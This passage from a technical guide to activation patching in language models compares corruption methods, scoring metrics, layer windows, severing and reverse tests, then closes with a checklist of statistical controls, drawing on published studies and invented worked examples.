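Zhang and Nanda suspected that noise disrupts the model's normal processing. Their evidence comes from a different task, in which GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". At the last prompt token, a few attention heads called name movers copy the name they attend to. On clean prompts, these heads gave the right name 0.58 of their attention on average. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the second "John" with "Mary", which makes "John" the right answer, the heads behaved as before with the names switched. When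 they instead added noise to the second "John", attention to "Mary" fell to 0.26, and "John" received 0.21.

The split attention alone is weak evidence of a broken mechanism. The second "John" identifies the name already used, and even working heads might divide their attention without that clue. To test this further, Zhang and Nanda restored the clean values of earlier heads that steer the name movers away from the repeated name. Recovery was 1.04 under replacement but only 0.49 under noise. The name movers were again receiving the right signal from those heads, so something else in the noisy run was still interfering with them.

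Noise also gave one first-layer head a negative score, which would suggest that the head makes the right answer less likely. On clean prompts, though, this head helps by detecting that "John" occurs twice. Zhang and Nanda found that noise largely removed its usual attention pattern, which makes sense because the head reads the noisy embedding directly.

They recommended using replacement whenever possible and noise when no suitable match exists, but they did not conclude that results from noise are illusory or inflated. Noise does not always give the higher peak. When GPT-J solved additions and subtractions, replacement gave peaks up to four times as sharp, and for multiplication the two methods nearly agreed.

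### Tests on newer models

Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, repeated the comparison on Gaperon-8B. A three-word Latin phrase, which its developers planted in the training data, makes this model switch from English to French. To remove the phrase, Kulumba and colleagues replaced the embeddings of its nine tokens either with random noise or with the embeddings of common English words such as "the" and "of". They then restored the state at the last prompt token, where the phrase ends, and measured how strongly the model preferred French.

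With noise, the model's text was unusable in six of ten test cases, consisting of things like repeated characters, code fragments and HTML tags. Noise and English words still gave similar recoveries after most of the layers compared, differing by no more than about three percentage points after layers 7, 15 and 31. After layer 3, however, recovery was 1% with noise and 47% with English words.

By their account, the difference arises because attention heads in layers 4 to 7 still have to collect the rest of the phrase from the earlier tokens. If those tokens contain noise, the heads receive unusable input and the restored state cannot make up for it, whereas restoration is more likely to succeed if the tokens contain ordinary words. The same could happen with a landmark's name. If so, the two corruptions should disagree most in the early layers, where attention is still combining the parts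 of the name, and the start of a curve's rise would be less reliable than its plateau.

Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues found good agreement between image edits and noise in later layers too. They looked for the first layer at which restoring the last prompt token gives a recovery above 0.5. In models of 64, 28 and 48 layers, this was layer 44, 18 and 26 respectively with edited images, and layer 45, 19 and 24 with noise. The noise figures come only from the 62 of 198 runs in which noise had changed the verdict.

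These two studies suggest that the layer where information reaches the last prompt token doesn't depend much on the type of corruption. But neither study is about recalling facts, and neither restores feed-forward outputs at the last subject token, where the difference in GPT-2 XL was so large. Kulumba and colleagues recommend checking any result against a second corruption, which takes little compute when the experiment covers only one position. In 2026 researchers still use both methods to study facts. Lu and colleagues add noise, while Hochman and colleagues replace the subject.

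### Which tokens to corrupt

The shape of the curve depends on whether the replacement changes all of the subject's tokens or only some of them. In the invented model from the two-token example, layer 1 assembles the name at the second token and layer 4 copies the attribute to the last prompt token. The table shows the model's recovery after restoring one subject token at layers 0 to 5.

| Corrupted tokens | Restoring the first token | Restoring the second token |
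|---|---|---|
| both | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 |
| second only | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 |
| first only | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 |

When the prompts differ in one token, that token's recovery starts at 1, just as it does for a one-token subject. If the changed token is the last of the subject, the early rise in its curve disappears, even though the model is the same. An experimenter who saw only the second row might think the whole name is available from the start. When only the first token changes, the rise at the second token remains, because attention still has to move information about the first token to the second token's position.

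Real models show the same effect. Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues also used pairs of requests that differ in one word, such as "Can I stand behind the railing?" and "Can I stand beyond the railing?" Restoring the changed word in the first layers gave average recoveries that peaked at 0.99 to 1.02 in the three models. These values are close to what the design guarantees, so they don't show that those layers do anything special. Restoring the word in later layers had less effect because attention had already moved the information to other positions. Results for such pairs, like those for one-token subjects, belong in a separate plot.

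Corrupting a different part of the prompt can reveal different components. In most of their experiments on the sentence about John and Mary, Zhang and Nanda corrupted the second "John" and missed at least two of the three name movers. When they instead corrupted the first "John" and "Mary", they found all three with almost every combination of corruption and score, but no longer found the heads that steer the name movers. Corrupting the second "John" tests how the model works out which name to choose, while corrupting the two earlier names tests how it retrieves the chosen one.

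An experimenter can also corrupt the relation in a factual prompt, for example by keeping "The Space Needle" and changing the words after it so that the prompt asks for the opening year. The states at the subject are then the same in both runs, so restoring them has no effect at any layer, and the trace can show only how the model processes the question. *PRISM Edit* (2026), which deals with facts that change over time, corrupts the subject tokens and the time tokens separately and produces a map of indirect effects for each.

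Meng and colleagues tested whether the last subject token stands out only because it is normally also the last corrupted token. When they added noise to the token after the subject as well, the effects were still concentrated at the last subject token. The effects became somewhat smaller, which they attributed to the extra noise making the relation harder for the model to process.

### Probability, logit difference and KL divergence

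The probability of the right answer is the most direct score, and Meng and colleagues use it. The logit difference compares the right answer with one wrong answer, often called the foil. A logit is the raw score the model gives a token before it turns all the scores into probabilities, so for the Space Needle with Paris as the foil the score is

$$s = \mathrm{logit}(\text{Seattle}) - \mathrm{logit}(\text{Paris})$$

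The third option is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the whole distribution $P$ over next tokens is from the clean distribution:

$$D(P_{\text{clean}}\,\|\,P) = \sum_t P_{\text{clean}}(t)\,\log\frac{P_{\text{clean}}(t)}{P(t)}$$

The divergence is 0 when the two distributions are the same, so recovery here is the share of the corrupted run's divergence that restoring the activation removes.

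To see how these scores can disagree, take an invented model with only three possible next tokens, "Seattle", "Paris" and "the". Their logits are 5, 1 and 2 in the clean run, and 1, 1 and 3 in the corrupted run. Three different restorations give the following recoveries:

| Effect of the restoration | Restored logits | Probability | Logit difference | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| raises both cities by 2 | 3, 3, 3 | 0.27 | 0 | 0.56 |
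| raises only "Seattle" by 2 | 3, 1, 3 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| lowers only "Paris" by 2 | 1, −1, 3 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.03 |

In the first row, the restored component carries the information that the answer is a city, but not which one. Restoring it improves the probability and KL divergence scores but not the logit difference. Zhang and Nanda prefer the logit difference partly because, on the name task, a head that promotes all names equally should not count as part of the mechanism that picks the right one. The logit difference is usually suitable for finding which layers supply the specific city, but it misses the part of the process that leads the model to answer with a city at all.

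The last two rows show a weakness of the logit difference, which can rise either because the right answer's logit went up or because the wrong answer's went down. Lu and colleagues therefore reported the two changes separately. Their expert in layer 44 raised the logit difference by 0.463 on average, of which 0.394 came from a higher logit for the right answer and 0.069 from a lower logit for the wrong one. The right answer became more probable in 67.2% of cases but never became the model's top choice.

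The choice of foil also affects the score. With a replaced subject, the natural foil is the answer to the second prompt. The experimenter has to choose one when using noise, and Lu and colleagues used the false objects that CounterFact supplies. For "Virginia State Route 33 is located in", the right answer is "Virginia" and the foil is "Milan". A component that promoted American places in general would score well on this comparison without identifying the state. Using several foils reduces the dependence on any one of them. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) uses four answer options and compares the change in the right option's logit with the average change over all four.

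Probability has a different problem. It cannot fall below zero, so the indirect effect can never be lower than minus the corrupted run's probability. If the corruption has already reduced "Seattle" to 0.001, a component that works against the right answer can lower it by at most 0.001, and the experimenter will probably not notice. GPT-2 small has two attention heads that make the right name less likely. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the second "John", the probability of "Mary" was only 0.03 in the corrupted run, and one of these heads had an effect of −0.022, too small for their detection threshold of two standard deviations from the mean. When they replaced all three names with unrelated ones, the probability fell to 0.0005 and neither head was detected. Both were still detectable with the logit difference, because logits have no lower limit.

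Scoring by probability also exaggerates large effects relative to small ones. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 0.01 in the corrupted run and the other logits stay fixed. Raising its logit by 1 increases the probability by about 0.017, while raising it by 3 increases it by about 0.159. The logit change is three times as large, but the probability change is more than nine times as large, which makes peaks look sharper.

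That may be part of the reason for another of Zhang and Nanda's findings on GPT-2 XL. They restored feed-forward outputs at every token, again in windows of five layers, and added up the effects over all layers. Then they divided the total for the last subject token by the total for the middle subject tokens:

| Corruption | Ratio by probability | Ratio by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| replacement | 4.33 | 1.22 |
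| noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

The last subject token has by far the largest effect under both corruptions when the score is probability. When the score is logit difference, it is only slightly ahead under replacement, and the middle tokens have a larger total effect under noise. The claim that factual recall in feed-forward blocks is concentrated at the last subject token therefore depends partly on the choice of score. Zhang and Nanda saw the same tendency in GPT-J.

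Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues found that the choice of score mattered much less. Switching from probability to logit difference moved the layer at which the last prompt token takes over by at most one layer. But their models answer only "Yes" or "No", and the researchers compute the probability of "Yes" directly from the difference between the two logits, so the two scores must rank the layers in the same order within any one pair of prompts. A factual prompt has thousands of possible next tokens, so the ranking can change, as it does in the three-token example. An experimenter who saves the logits of the right answer and the foil along with the full probabilities can compute all three scores from the same runs.

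## Separating attention from feed-forward blocks

Restoring a residual-stream state restores everything the model has added at that token so far, so a high score doesn't show which block added the useful part. To narrow this down, the experimenter can restore the output of a single block instead of the whole state. They can also restore the whole state but stop later blocks from responding to it, which is called severing.

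### Restoring one block's output

During the clean run, the experimenter saves the attention and feed-forward outputs at every position and layer, along with the states. To test the feed-forward block of layer $l$ at position $i$, they overwrite only that block's output in the corrupted run. The state after the layer is then

$$\tilde h_i^{(l)} = h_{i*}^{(l-1)} + a_{i*}^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

where asterisks mark corrupted values, so only the last term is clean. To test attention, they overwrite $a_i^{(l)}$ instead. In GPT-2 the feed-forward block of the same layer then works from a partly restored input, and the score includes its response. In GPT-J, where the two blocks run in parallel, later blocks respond but that one does not.

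This experiment can tell apart models that give identical curves for whole states. The two-token example has three versions of this kind: the feed-forward blocks of layers 2 and 3 add 1 each, the block of layer 2 adds the full 2, or the block of layer 5 looks the attribute up at the last prompt token. Restoring block outputs gives these recoveries:

| Restored output | Layers 2 and 3 add 1 each | Layer 2 adds 2 | Layer 5 looks it up |
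|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, layer 1, second token | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Feed-forward, layer 2, second token | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Feed-forward, layer 3, second token | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Feed-forward, layers 2 and 3 together | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Attention, layer 4, last prompt token | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Feed-forward, layer 5, last prompt token | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The feed-forward rows identify the block that supplies the attribute in each version. The attention rows are harder to interpret. The model needs layer 1, but that layer scores 0 because its output contains only the first half of the name and the second half is still damaged. Layer 4 only copies, but it scores 1 in every version because its restored output already reflects what earlier blocks contributed, as in the "Nobel Peace" example. A high score means that the block's clean output is enough to restore the answer, whether the block took the information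 from its own weights or passed on what it received.

### Ten-layer windows in GPT-2 XL

In GPT-2 XL, Meng and colleagues found that restoring a single attention or feed-forward output generally had a negligible effect. They concluded that the decisive information builds up over several layers, so they restored ten adjacent outputs at a time. Each run of ten, or restoration window, covers about a fifth of the model's 48 layers. The result plotted at layer $l$ comes from the window spanning layers $l-4$ to $l+5$.

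The table gives the average effects over the 1,000 facts. Each recovery is the indirect effect divided by the average total effect of 18.6 points.

| Restored window | Position | Centre of the best window | Indirect effect (points) | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward | last subject token | layer 17 | 6.6 | 0.35 |
| Attention | last subject token | – | 1.6 | 0.09 |
| Attention | last prompt token | layer 32 | 8.0 | 0.43 |

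At the last subject token, the feed-forward blocks therefore have about four times the effect of attention, while attention has its largest effect where the model makes its prediction. Meng and colleagues take this to mean that feed-forward blocks in the middle layers recall properties of the subject, and that attention in higher layers copies them to the end of the prompt. The result fits this account, but restoring an attention output at "of" would score well no matter what attention had copied there, as layer 4 does in the example.

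The average also hides differences between facts. When Meng and colleagues picked the best feed-forward window separately for each text, the average probability of the right answer rose to 23.6%, close to the 27.0% of the clean run. Doing the same for attention gave 19.4%. Picking the highest of many noisy scores inflates these figures somewhat, as it does with whole states, but they suggest that the best window often differs between facts.

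*What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) repeated the tracing and found the division between early feed-forward blocks and late attention less stable than Meng and colleagues suggest. The division is a tendency across many facts, and many individual factual traces did not show it. For subject-verb agreement, the order was reversed, with the strongest attention effects around layer 25 and the strongest feed-forward effects in layers 30 to 35.

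### Why a window peak is not a layer peak

The feed-forward peak plotted at layer 17 measures the combined effect of patching layers 13 to 22. It would look the same whether one of those ten blocks produced most of the effect or each contributed a little.

Two hypothetical cases show how far the plotted layer can be from the blocks that matter. If only layer 17's block has an effect, every window that includes it scores the same, so the curve is flat from layer 12 to layer 21 and the single block looks like a broad region. If instead the blocks of layers 13 and 22 have an effect only when the experimenter restores both, just one window contains the pair. That window is centred on layer 17, so the plot has a sharp peak there even though layer 17's own block has no effect.

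Meng and colleagues cut windows off at the model's first and last layers, so the window centred on layer 0 contains six outputs and the one centred on layer 47 contains five. Some of the curve's fall towards either end may come from restoring fewer outputs.

A window of the same width also covers a different share of each model. Ten layers are more than a third of GPT-J's 28. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) used windows of five feed-forward outputs for that model and found that effects grow as the window gets wider. It counted a fact's effects as concentrated if at most three layers besides the best one reached half the maximum effect, and only 74 of 652 facts passed. But a fact that depended on exactly one block would raise five neighbouring windows equally, and so would fail this criterion. The low count is therefore weak evidence that facts are spread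 over many blocks.

### Comparing windows with single layers

If the effects of separate blocks added up, restoring a window of layers at once would give no information beyond single-layer tests. Zhang and Nanda tested whether they do in GPT-2 XL. They restored each feed-forward output at the last subject token on its own, then summed the effects over neighbouring layers. For a window of five centred on layer 4, for example, they added the effects of layers 2 to 6. They compared the highest sum in the middle layers with the highest effect of restoring a whole window at once.

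With noise as the corruption and probability as the score, restoring windows of 3, 5 and 10 layers jointly gave peaks 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as summing the effects of restoring each layer alone. Across other scores and corruptions, the joint peak was typically at least 20% higher. Restoring single layers gave only a weak peak, at layer 15, so using windows made a faint pattern look much more distinct.

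Zhang and Nanda offer two possible explanations. The first is that joint restoration keeps corrupted information from flowing through the window. Suppose that restoring block A adds 1 to the score, but block B, still working from a corrupted name, then subtracts 0.5. Restoring B alone adds 1. The separate effects, 0.5 and 1, sum to 1.5, while restoring both blocks adds 2 because B no longer subtracts 0.5. The second explanation is that the layers of a window together carry out a computation that none of them can do alone, as the blocks of layers 13 and 22 do in the invented case above.

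Scoring by probability can also inflate a window's measured effect, because it exaggerates large effects. If the right answer starts at a probability of 0.01 and three blocks each raise its logit by 1, their joint effect on probability is about three times the sum of their separate effects, even though their logit effects are additive. This exaggeration cannot explain the whole difference, because Zhang and Nanda also saw it when scoring by logit difference.

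*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) puts the general point as a theorem. For two components, it comes down to

$$\mathrm{IE}(A,B) = \mathrm{IE}(A) + \mathrm{IE}(B) + x(A,B)$$

where $x(A,B)$ is a cross-interaction that appears only when the experimenter patches both. With more components, there is such a term for every pair and every larger subset. No number of single-component tests can measure these terms, so separate scores need not predict what a group does. If the two peaks in Zhang and Nanda's comparison fall at the same layer, cross-interactions account for about 29%, 43% and 37% of the joint effect.

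The cross-interaction can also be negative. If two blocks write the same information and one copy is enough, each scores 1 alone and the pair still scores 1. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) treats a joint effect smaller than the sum of the separate effects as a sign of redundancy and a larger one as a sign of synergy.

Zhang and Nanda advise trying single layers first, using windows only if the individual effects seem too small, and interpreting a window's result as the joint effect of its layers. Researchers often need windows for block outputs. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* uses windows of ten layers because one block's contribution is too small to recover the prediction. The two methods sometimes agree. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026), which studies how vision-language models read values from bar charts, repeated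 its single-layer tests with windows of two and four layers. The windows generally raised recovery but didn't change the main pattern across depth.

Testing one layer at a time can give a different result from testing a window of layers. Guo, Mao and Guo (2026), in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, traced facts in LLaDA-8B, a model that fills in hidden tokens and uses bidirectional attention. With ten-layer windows, they found two peaks at the subject, in layers 0 to 8 and layers 18 to 25, both dominated by feed-forward blocks. When they tested single layers, only the attention in layer 0 stood out, with a recovery of about 0.23, while no feed-forward block exceeded about 0.03. They concluded that the later peak is an artefact of adding up many small contributions.

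The early feed-forward blocks have equally small effects on their own. Eight blocks at 0.03 would add up to 0.24 at most, yet restoring the blocks of layers 1 to 8 together gave 0.781. Also restoring the attention of layer 0 raised this to 0.943. Small single-layer scores therefore do not justify dismissing the later peak while accepting the early one. Guo and colleagues base that choice on further analyses, from which they argue that the later layers pass on information the early layers have already retrieved.

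They also suggest that the early feed-forward blocks depend on layer 0's attention output. This may well be true, but the combined score does not test it, because the restored feed-forward outputs come from a run in which that attention was intact. To test it, an experimenter would have to restore the attention output while keeping the feed-forward blocks from responding to it.

When the effects of single blocks are small, the largest may be largest only by chance. Lu and colleagues guarded against this when they restored whole feed-forward outputs rather than single experts, by selecting layers on one set of facts and measuring their effects on another.

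### Severing

Severing starts from an ordinary restored run and blocks one kind of route through the network. To sever the feed-forward blocks at the last subject token:

1. Do the corrupted run and save the feed-forward output at that token in every layer.
2. Start again from the same damaged embeddings and restore the clean state at that token after layer $l$.
3. In every later layer, overwrite the feed-forward output at that token with its saved corrupted value.
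4. Let the model compute everything else as usual and record the score.
5. Compare the score with that of the ordinary restored run.

After any later layer $k$, the state at that token is

$$\hat h_i^{(k)} = h_i^{(l)} + \sum_{j=l+1}^{k}\left(\hat a_i^{(j)} + m_{i*}^{(j)}\right)$$

Attention can still read the restored state $h_i^{(l)}$, but the later feed-forward blocks at this token cannot change their outputs in response to it. To sever attention instead, the experimenter freezes the attention outputs at the same token. Attention at later tokens stays unfrozen in both cases, since otherwise the restored state could not affect the prediction.

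In the first version of the two-token example, the feed-forward outputs in the corrupted run are 0, because the whole name is never present. Severing at the second token gives these recoveries:

| State restored after layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing severed | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Feed-forward blocks severed | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Attention severed | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

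Restoring whole states gives layers 1, 2 and 3 the same score, but severing gives them different scores. The state after layer 1 identifies the subject but holds none of the attribute, so restoring it does not help once the later blocks cannot respond. The state after layer 2 holds half the attribute, and the state after layer 3 holds all of it. Severing can therefore distinguish a state that already contains the answer from one that only lets later blocks produce it.

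The severed curve matches the attribution patching curve for this example, because a zero gradient through the later feed-forward blocks has the same effect as freezing them.

The other two versions of the example give different severed curves. If layer 2 supplies the whole attribute, the recoveries are 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0. If layer 5 looks up the attribute at the last prompt token, the recoveries are 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, the same as without severing, because the frozen blocks contribute nothing in that version.

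Severing a block tests whether its output is necessary for recovery, whereas restoring the output tests whether it is sufficient. Suppose the blocks of layers 2 and 3 both write the complete attribute and one copy is enough. Restoring either output gives a recovery of 1. If the experimenter instead restores the state after layer 1 and freezes only the block of layer 2, recovery is still 1, because the block of layer 3 also writes the attribute.

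### The severed curves for GPT-2 XL and GPT-J

When Meng and colleagues severed the feed-forward blocks at the last subject token in GPT-2 XL, the states of the lowest layers lost their effect, while the effect of states in higher layers depended little on the later blocks. Severing also matters less at higher layers in the example, where it removes all the recovery after layer 1, half of it after layer 2 and none after layer 3. They saw no similar change when they severed attention, and concluded that feed-forward computation in the middle layers is essential for recalling a fact.

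This result is better evidence for their account than the window peak, because it doesn't depend on restoring ten outputs at once. But the experiment freezes many blocks together, so it supports a claim about the middle feed-forward blocks as a group. It also doesn't show whether these blocks retrieve the city from their own weights or transform information that the restored state already contains in another form.

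Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, repeated the experiment on GPT-J with 501 facts that the model predicts correctly. They used severing to decide which layers to edit with MEMIT, the paper's method for changing thousands of facts at once by editing a model's weights. Freezing the feed-forward blocks opened a large gap between the severed and ordinary curves, and the gap shrank after layer 8. They selected layers 3 to 8, where the gap was largest, and spread each new fact over the feed-forward weights of all six. The earlier GPT-2 XL work had used the same test to pick a single layer.

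Choosing the layers with the largest gap can select a range that starts and ends too early. The gap after layer $l$ measures what all the feed-forward blocks above $l$ contribute, and does not directly measure the contribution of layer $l$'s own block. In the two-token example, the gap is 1 after layer 1, whose feed-forward block does nothing, and 0 after layer 3, whose block supplies half the attribute. A block's contribution appears as the fall in the gap from one layer to the next, which is 0.5 across each of layers 2 and 3. By this reading, if GPT-J's gap stayed level up to layer 8 and only then shrank, the blocks responsible would be above layer 8. Real blocks interact, so the falls give only a rough guide.

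### What severing attention can miss

The two methods also give different results for attention in GPT-J. Meng and colleagues found that restoring ten-layer windows of attention outputs had a strong effect in the earliest layers at the last subject token, but severing attention at that token did not shift the curve. They suggest that early attention recognises the subject's name and combines its parts, but is not important for recalling facts about the subject.

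That is plausible, but severing attention could hardly have detected the first of these roles. In a restored run, attention at "le" can collect only damaged information from "Space" and "Need", so freezing it has almost no effect. Restoring the attention output does supply the missing information, because the saved value comes from a run with an intact name. If severing attention has little effect, that shows only that attention at this token does little with the restored state, not that the model could have built that state without attention.

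Severing attention blocks can also reduce the indirect effect. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) severed each kind of block in the layers where its effects were most concentrated, using 100 facts per model. In GPT-2 XL, severing feed-forward blocks reduced the indirect effect by 70%, and severing attention reduced it by 31%. This is a clear difference, but not the complete contrast that Meng and colleagues describe. In Qwen-based models, the restoration results suggested that early attention mattered, but severing it changed little.

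*Assessing Knowledge Editing in Language Models via Relation Perspective* (2023), which focuses on relations rather than subjects, found that severing attention in layers 10 to 20 made a significant difference at the last corrupted token. It concluded that these attention parameters help store memory about relations. The result supports only the weaker claim that the restored state acts partly through attention in those layers, because severing would have the same effect if attention only moved information stored elsewhere.

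The type of corruption also matters here because it determines what the frozen blocks write. In the example they write nothing, but when the subject is replaced with another, they write properties of the other subject, which compete with the right answer. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau, 2024) replaced Michael Jordan with Pelé, so the frozen outputs could add "soccer" to a restored state that favoured "basketball". Part of the loss may then come from this competition rather than from the missing contribution.

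Their model, Mamba, is a recurrent network without attention or feed-forward blocks. Each layer has one pathway that brings in information from earlier tokens, much as attention does, and another that acts as a gate. An output matrix combines the two. At the last subject token, severing any of the three greatly reduced the effect of states before layers 27 to 28. Severing the combined output reduced it most, but this also blocks both pathways, so it is weak evidence that the output matrix has a special role.

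Sen Sharma and colleagues also applied severing at the last prompt token, where freezing the combined output or the pathway from earlier tokens greatly reduced the effect of states in layers 47 to 50. The same step is useful for transformers. In the version of the two-token example that looks up the attribute in layer 5, severing feed-forward blocks at the subject does not locate the lookup, but restoring the state at the last prompt token after layer 4 and freezing layer 5's feed-forward block reduces recovery from 1 to 0.

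## Checking the result with the reverse test and controls

Every test so far puts clean values into a corrupted run. The reverse test does the opposite: the experimenter runs the model on the intact prompt and overwrites one state or block output with its value from the corrupted run. If "Seattle" becomes less likely, the rest of the intact run could not make up for the lost value. As a share of the total effect, the loss is

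$$\mathrm{loss}(i,l) = \frac{s_{\text{clean}} - s_{\text{reverse}}(i,l)}{\mathrm{TE}}$$

A loss of 0 means that the answer's score doesn't change, and a loss of 1 means that it falls to the score of the corrupted run.

Heimersheim and Nanda call restoration "denoising" and the reverse test "noising", even when the corruption is a different subject rather than noise. Neither result implies the other, because restoration shows whether a value is sufficient to bring the answer back when everything else is left corrupted, while the reverse test shows whether the value is necessary for keeping the answer when everything else starts out intact.

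### Redundant blocks and blocks that need each other

Two variants of the two-token example show how much the tests' results can differ. As before, the feed-forward blocks of layers 2 and 3 each add 1 to an attribute total, but now the score can only be 0 or 1. In the redundant variant, the score is 1 if the total is at least 1. In the joint variant, the score is 1 only if the total is 2.

| Feed-forward outputs replaced | Original: recovery | Original: loss | Redundant: recovery | Redundant: loss | Joint: recovery | Joint: loss |
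|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| layer 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| layer 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| both | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the redundant variant, restoring either block alone brings the answer back, and damaging one doesn't change the answer because the other still adds its 1. Someone who ran only the reverse test would wrongly conclude that neither block matters. Someone who ran only restorations would make the same mistake in the joint variant. *PatchLens* (2026), a guide to interpretability methods for non-experts, says that if a patch leaves the output unchanged, the relevant information was elsewhere. The joint variant is a counterexample, because each block supplies half of what the model needs, yet restoring only one leaves the output unchanged.

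Tests on whole states do not distinguish the three variants. In all three, restoring the second token gives recoveries of 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, and the reverse test gives losses of 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0. The results differ only at the embedding, which is necessary but not sufficient. For the first token, restoration gives 0 at every layer, while the reverse test gives a loss of 1 at the embedding and 0 afterwards. The reverse test therefore detects both halves of the name at the embedding, where restoration detects neither.

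For two blocks that do not feed each other, the gap between the two results has a simple meaning:

$$\mathrm{loss}(A) - \mathrm{recovery}(A) = \frac{x(A,B)}{\mathrm{TE}}$$

Here $x(A,B)$ is the cross-interaction, the part of the joint effect that restoring each block separately cannot reveal. The gap is 0 in the original example, −1 in the redundant variant and +1 in the joint one. With more than two blocks, the gap is the sum of all the interactions that involve $A$. Running both tests is therefore a quick way to check whether a block's score depends on the state of the others, although it does not show which ones.

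The formula breaks down when $A$ feeds $B$, because $B$ then recomputes its output after any change to $A$. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, get around this by forcing both outputs. They returned to the sentence about John and Mary in GPT-2 small, where some attention heads steer the name movers away from the repeated name. With $A$ as a steering head, $B$ as a name mover and a prime for a replaced output, they computed

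$$s(A',B') - s(A',B) - s(A,B') + s(A,B)$$

which is zero if replacing the name mover's output has the same effect whether or not the steering head has changed. Over the replacements they tried, it typically came to 2.6% of the name mover's usual effect, although the largest deviation in a typical run was 17%. They then fixed limits on its average size and met them on 24 new prompts. So on this task the two outputs contribute almost additively to the score. The experiment leaves out the main route between the heads, however, because a name mover with a forced output cannot react to the steering head. A comparison with heads outside the known mechanism was also inconclusive, and Kadu and colleagues treat the result as exploratory.

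### What can go wrong in the reverse test

The reverse test detects any kind of damage. A noisy state may disturb attention in later layers and remove the answer even if the model used nothing specific from the original state. Replacing the subject instead of adding noise makes the result easier to interpret. If a state from the Colosseum prompt changes the answer from "Paris" to "Rome", it carries information about the particular landmark, whereas a lower probability for "Paris" without a higher one for "Rome" could be due to general disruption.

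Heimersheim and Nanda observe that restoration tends to detect too little and the reverse test too much. They add that using prompts with only a small difference between them helps with both problems. They also describe a stricter reverse test for experimenters who already have a hypothesis about which components matter. The experimenter corrupts every component outside the proposed set at once and checks that the model still answers correctly. They recommend using prompts for this test that vary everything the hypothesis covers.

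Much of the evidence on how to run these experiments covers only one direction. Zhang and Nanda tested only restorations and left comparing them with the reverse test to future work, so their findings about noise, scores and windows may not apply to the reverse test.

### A checklist

A few inexpensive controls catch most of the errors that would make a layer curve meaningless.

1. Put clean states into the clean run. A large change in the output points to a bug, and tiny changes show the level of numerical noise. Kadu and colleagues measured this noise by repeating their runs in reverse order with a different batch size. In the comparison heads, only 111 of 268 measured interactions were more than ten times as large as the noise.
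2. Reproduce the recoveries that the design guarantees, such as 1 for the last prompt token after the last layer and 0 for any position before the first changed token. Code that never overwrites anything passes the clean-into-clean check but fails this one.
3. Restore states from an unrelated fact. They should not bring the answer back, and whatever recovery they do produce is not specific to the fact.
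4. Compute intervals over facts. Noise draws, layers and positions all reuse the same prompt, so they do not count as independent evidence.
5. Choose the layer on one set of prompts and measure its effect on another, including paraphrases. The best of many layers looks better than it is on the prompts that selected it.

The control with an unrelated fact is particularly useful when the test replaces the subject and measures the logit difference. Suppose the score is the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome", and it is +4 for the Eiffel Tower and −4 when the Colosseum replaces it. A patch that erases the Colosseum without adding information about the Eiffel Tower or any other landmark brings the score to about 0, which counts as a recovery of 0.5. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a patch can score well merely by breaking the model. Patching in a state from a landmark in a third city, such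 as the Parthenon, shows how much of the recovery comes just from erasing the Colosseum.

For the intervals, let $\sigma_f$ be the spread of the true effect between facts and $\sigma_n$ the spread between noise draws for one fact. With $N$ facts and $K$ draws each, the standard error of the average effect is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_f^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_n^2}{NK}}$$

With 100 facts, ten draws per fact, $\sigma_f = 0.3$ and $\sigma_n = 0.2$, the standard error is 0.031. Treating the thousand runs as independent would give 0.011 and make the interval almost three times too narrow. More draws per fact would barely reduce the standard error, because most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of facts.

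The bootstrap is a simple way to estimate the uncertainty in the result. The experimenter repeatedly draws a new sample of facts from the original one, with repeats allowed, and recomputes the result each time. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) resamples its source prompts 1,000 times to get 95% intervals. For recovery, the experimenter should recompute both the average indirect effect and the average total effect on each resample, then divide the first by the second. Facts that share a template or a relation are not fully independent, so Kadu and colleagues summarise their results first by prompt and then by template.

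Choosing the layer and measuring its effect on the same prompts adds an upward bias that these intervals do not cover. If 48 layers each had a true recovery of 0.30, estimated with independent errors of standard deviation 0.03, the highest estimate would average about 0.37. On new prompts, the estimate for that layer would average 0.30. Errors in neighbouring layers are usually correlated, which reduces the bias but does not remove it.

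A patching result applies only to the kind of prompt that produced it, and a layer can rank first because of the prompt's wording, as *KnowledgeDebugger* found with its three sentences about the Eiffel Tower. Repeating the test on paraphrases guards against this error. CounterFact supplies two paraphrases for each fact, so the check takes little extra work.

### A null result that the design rules out

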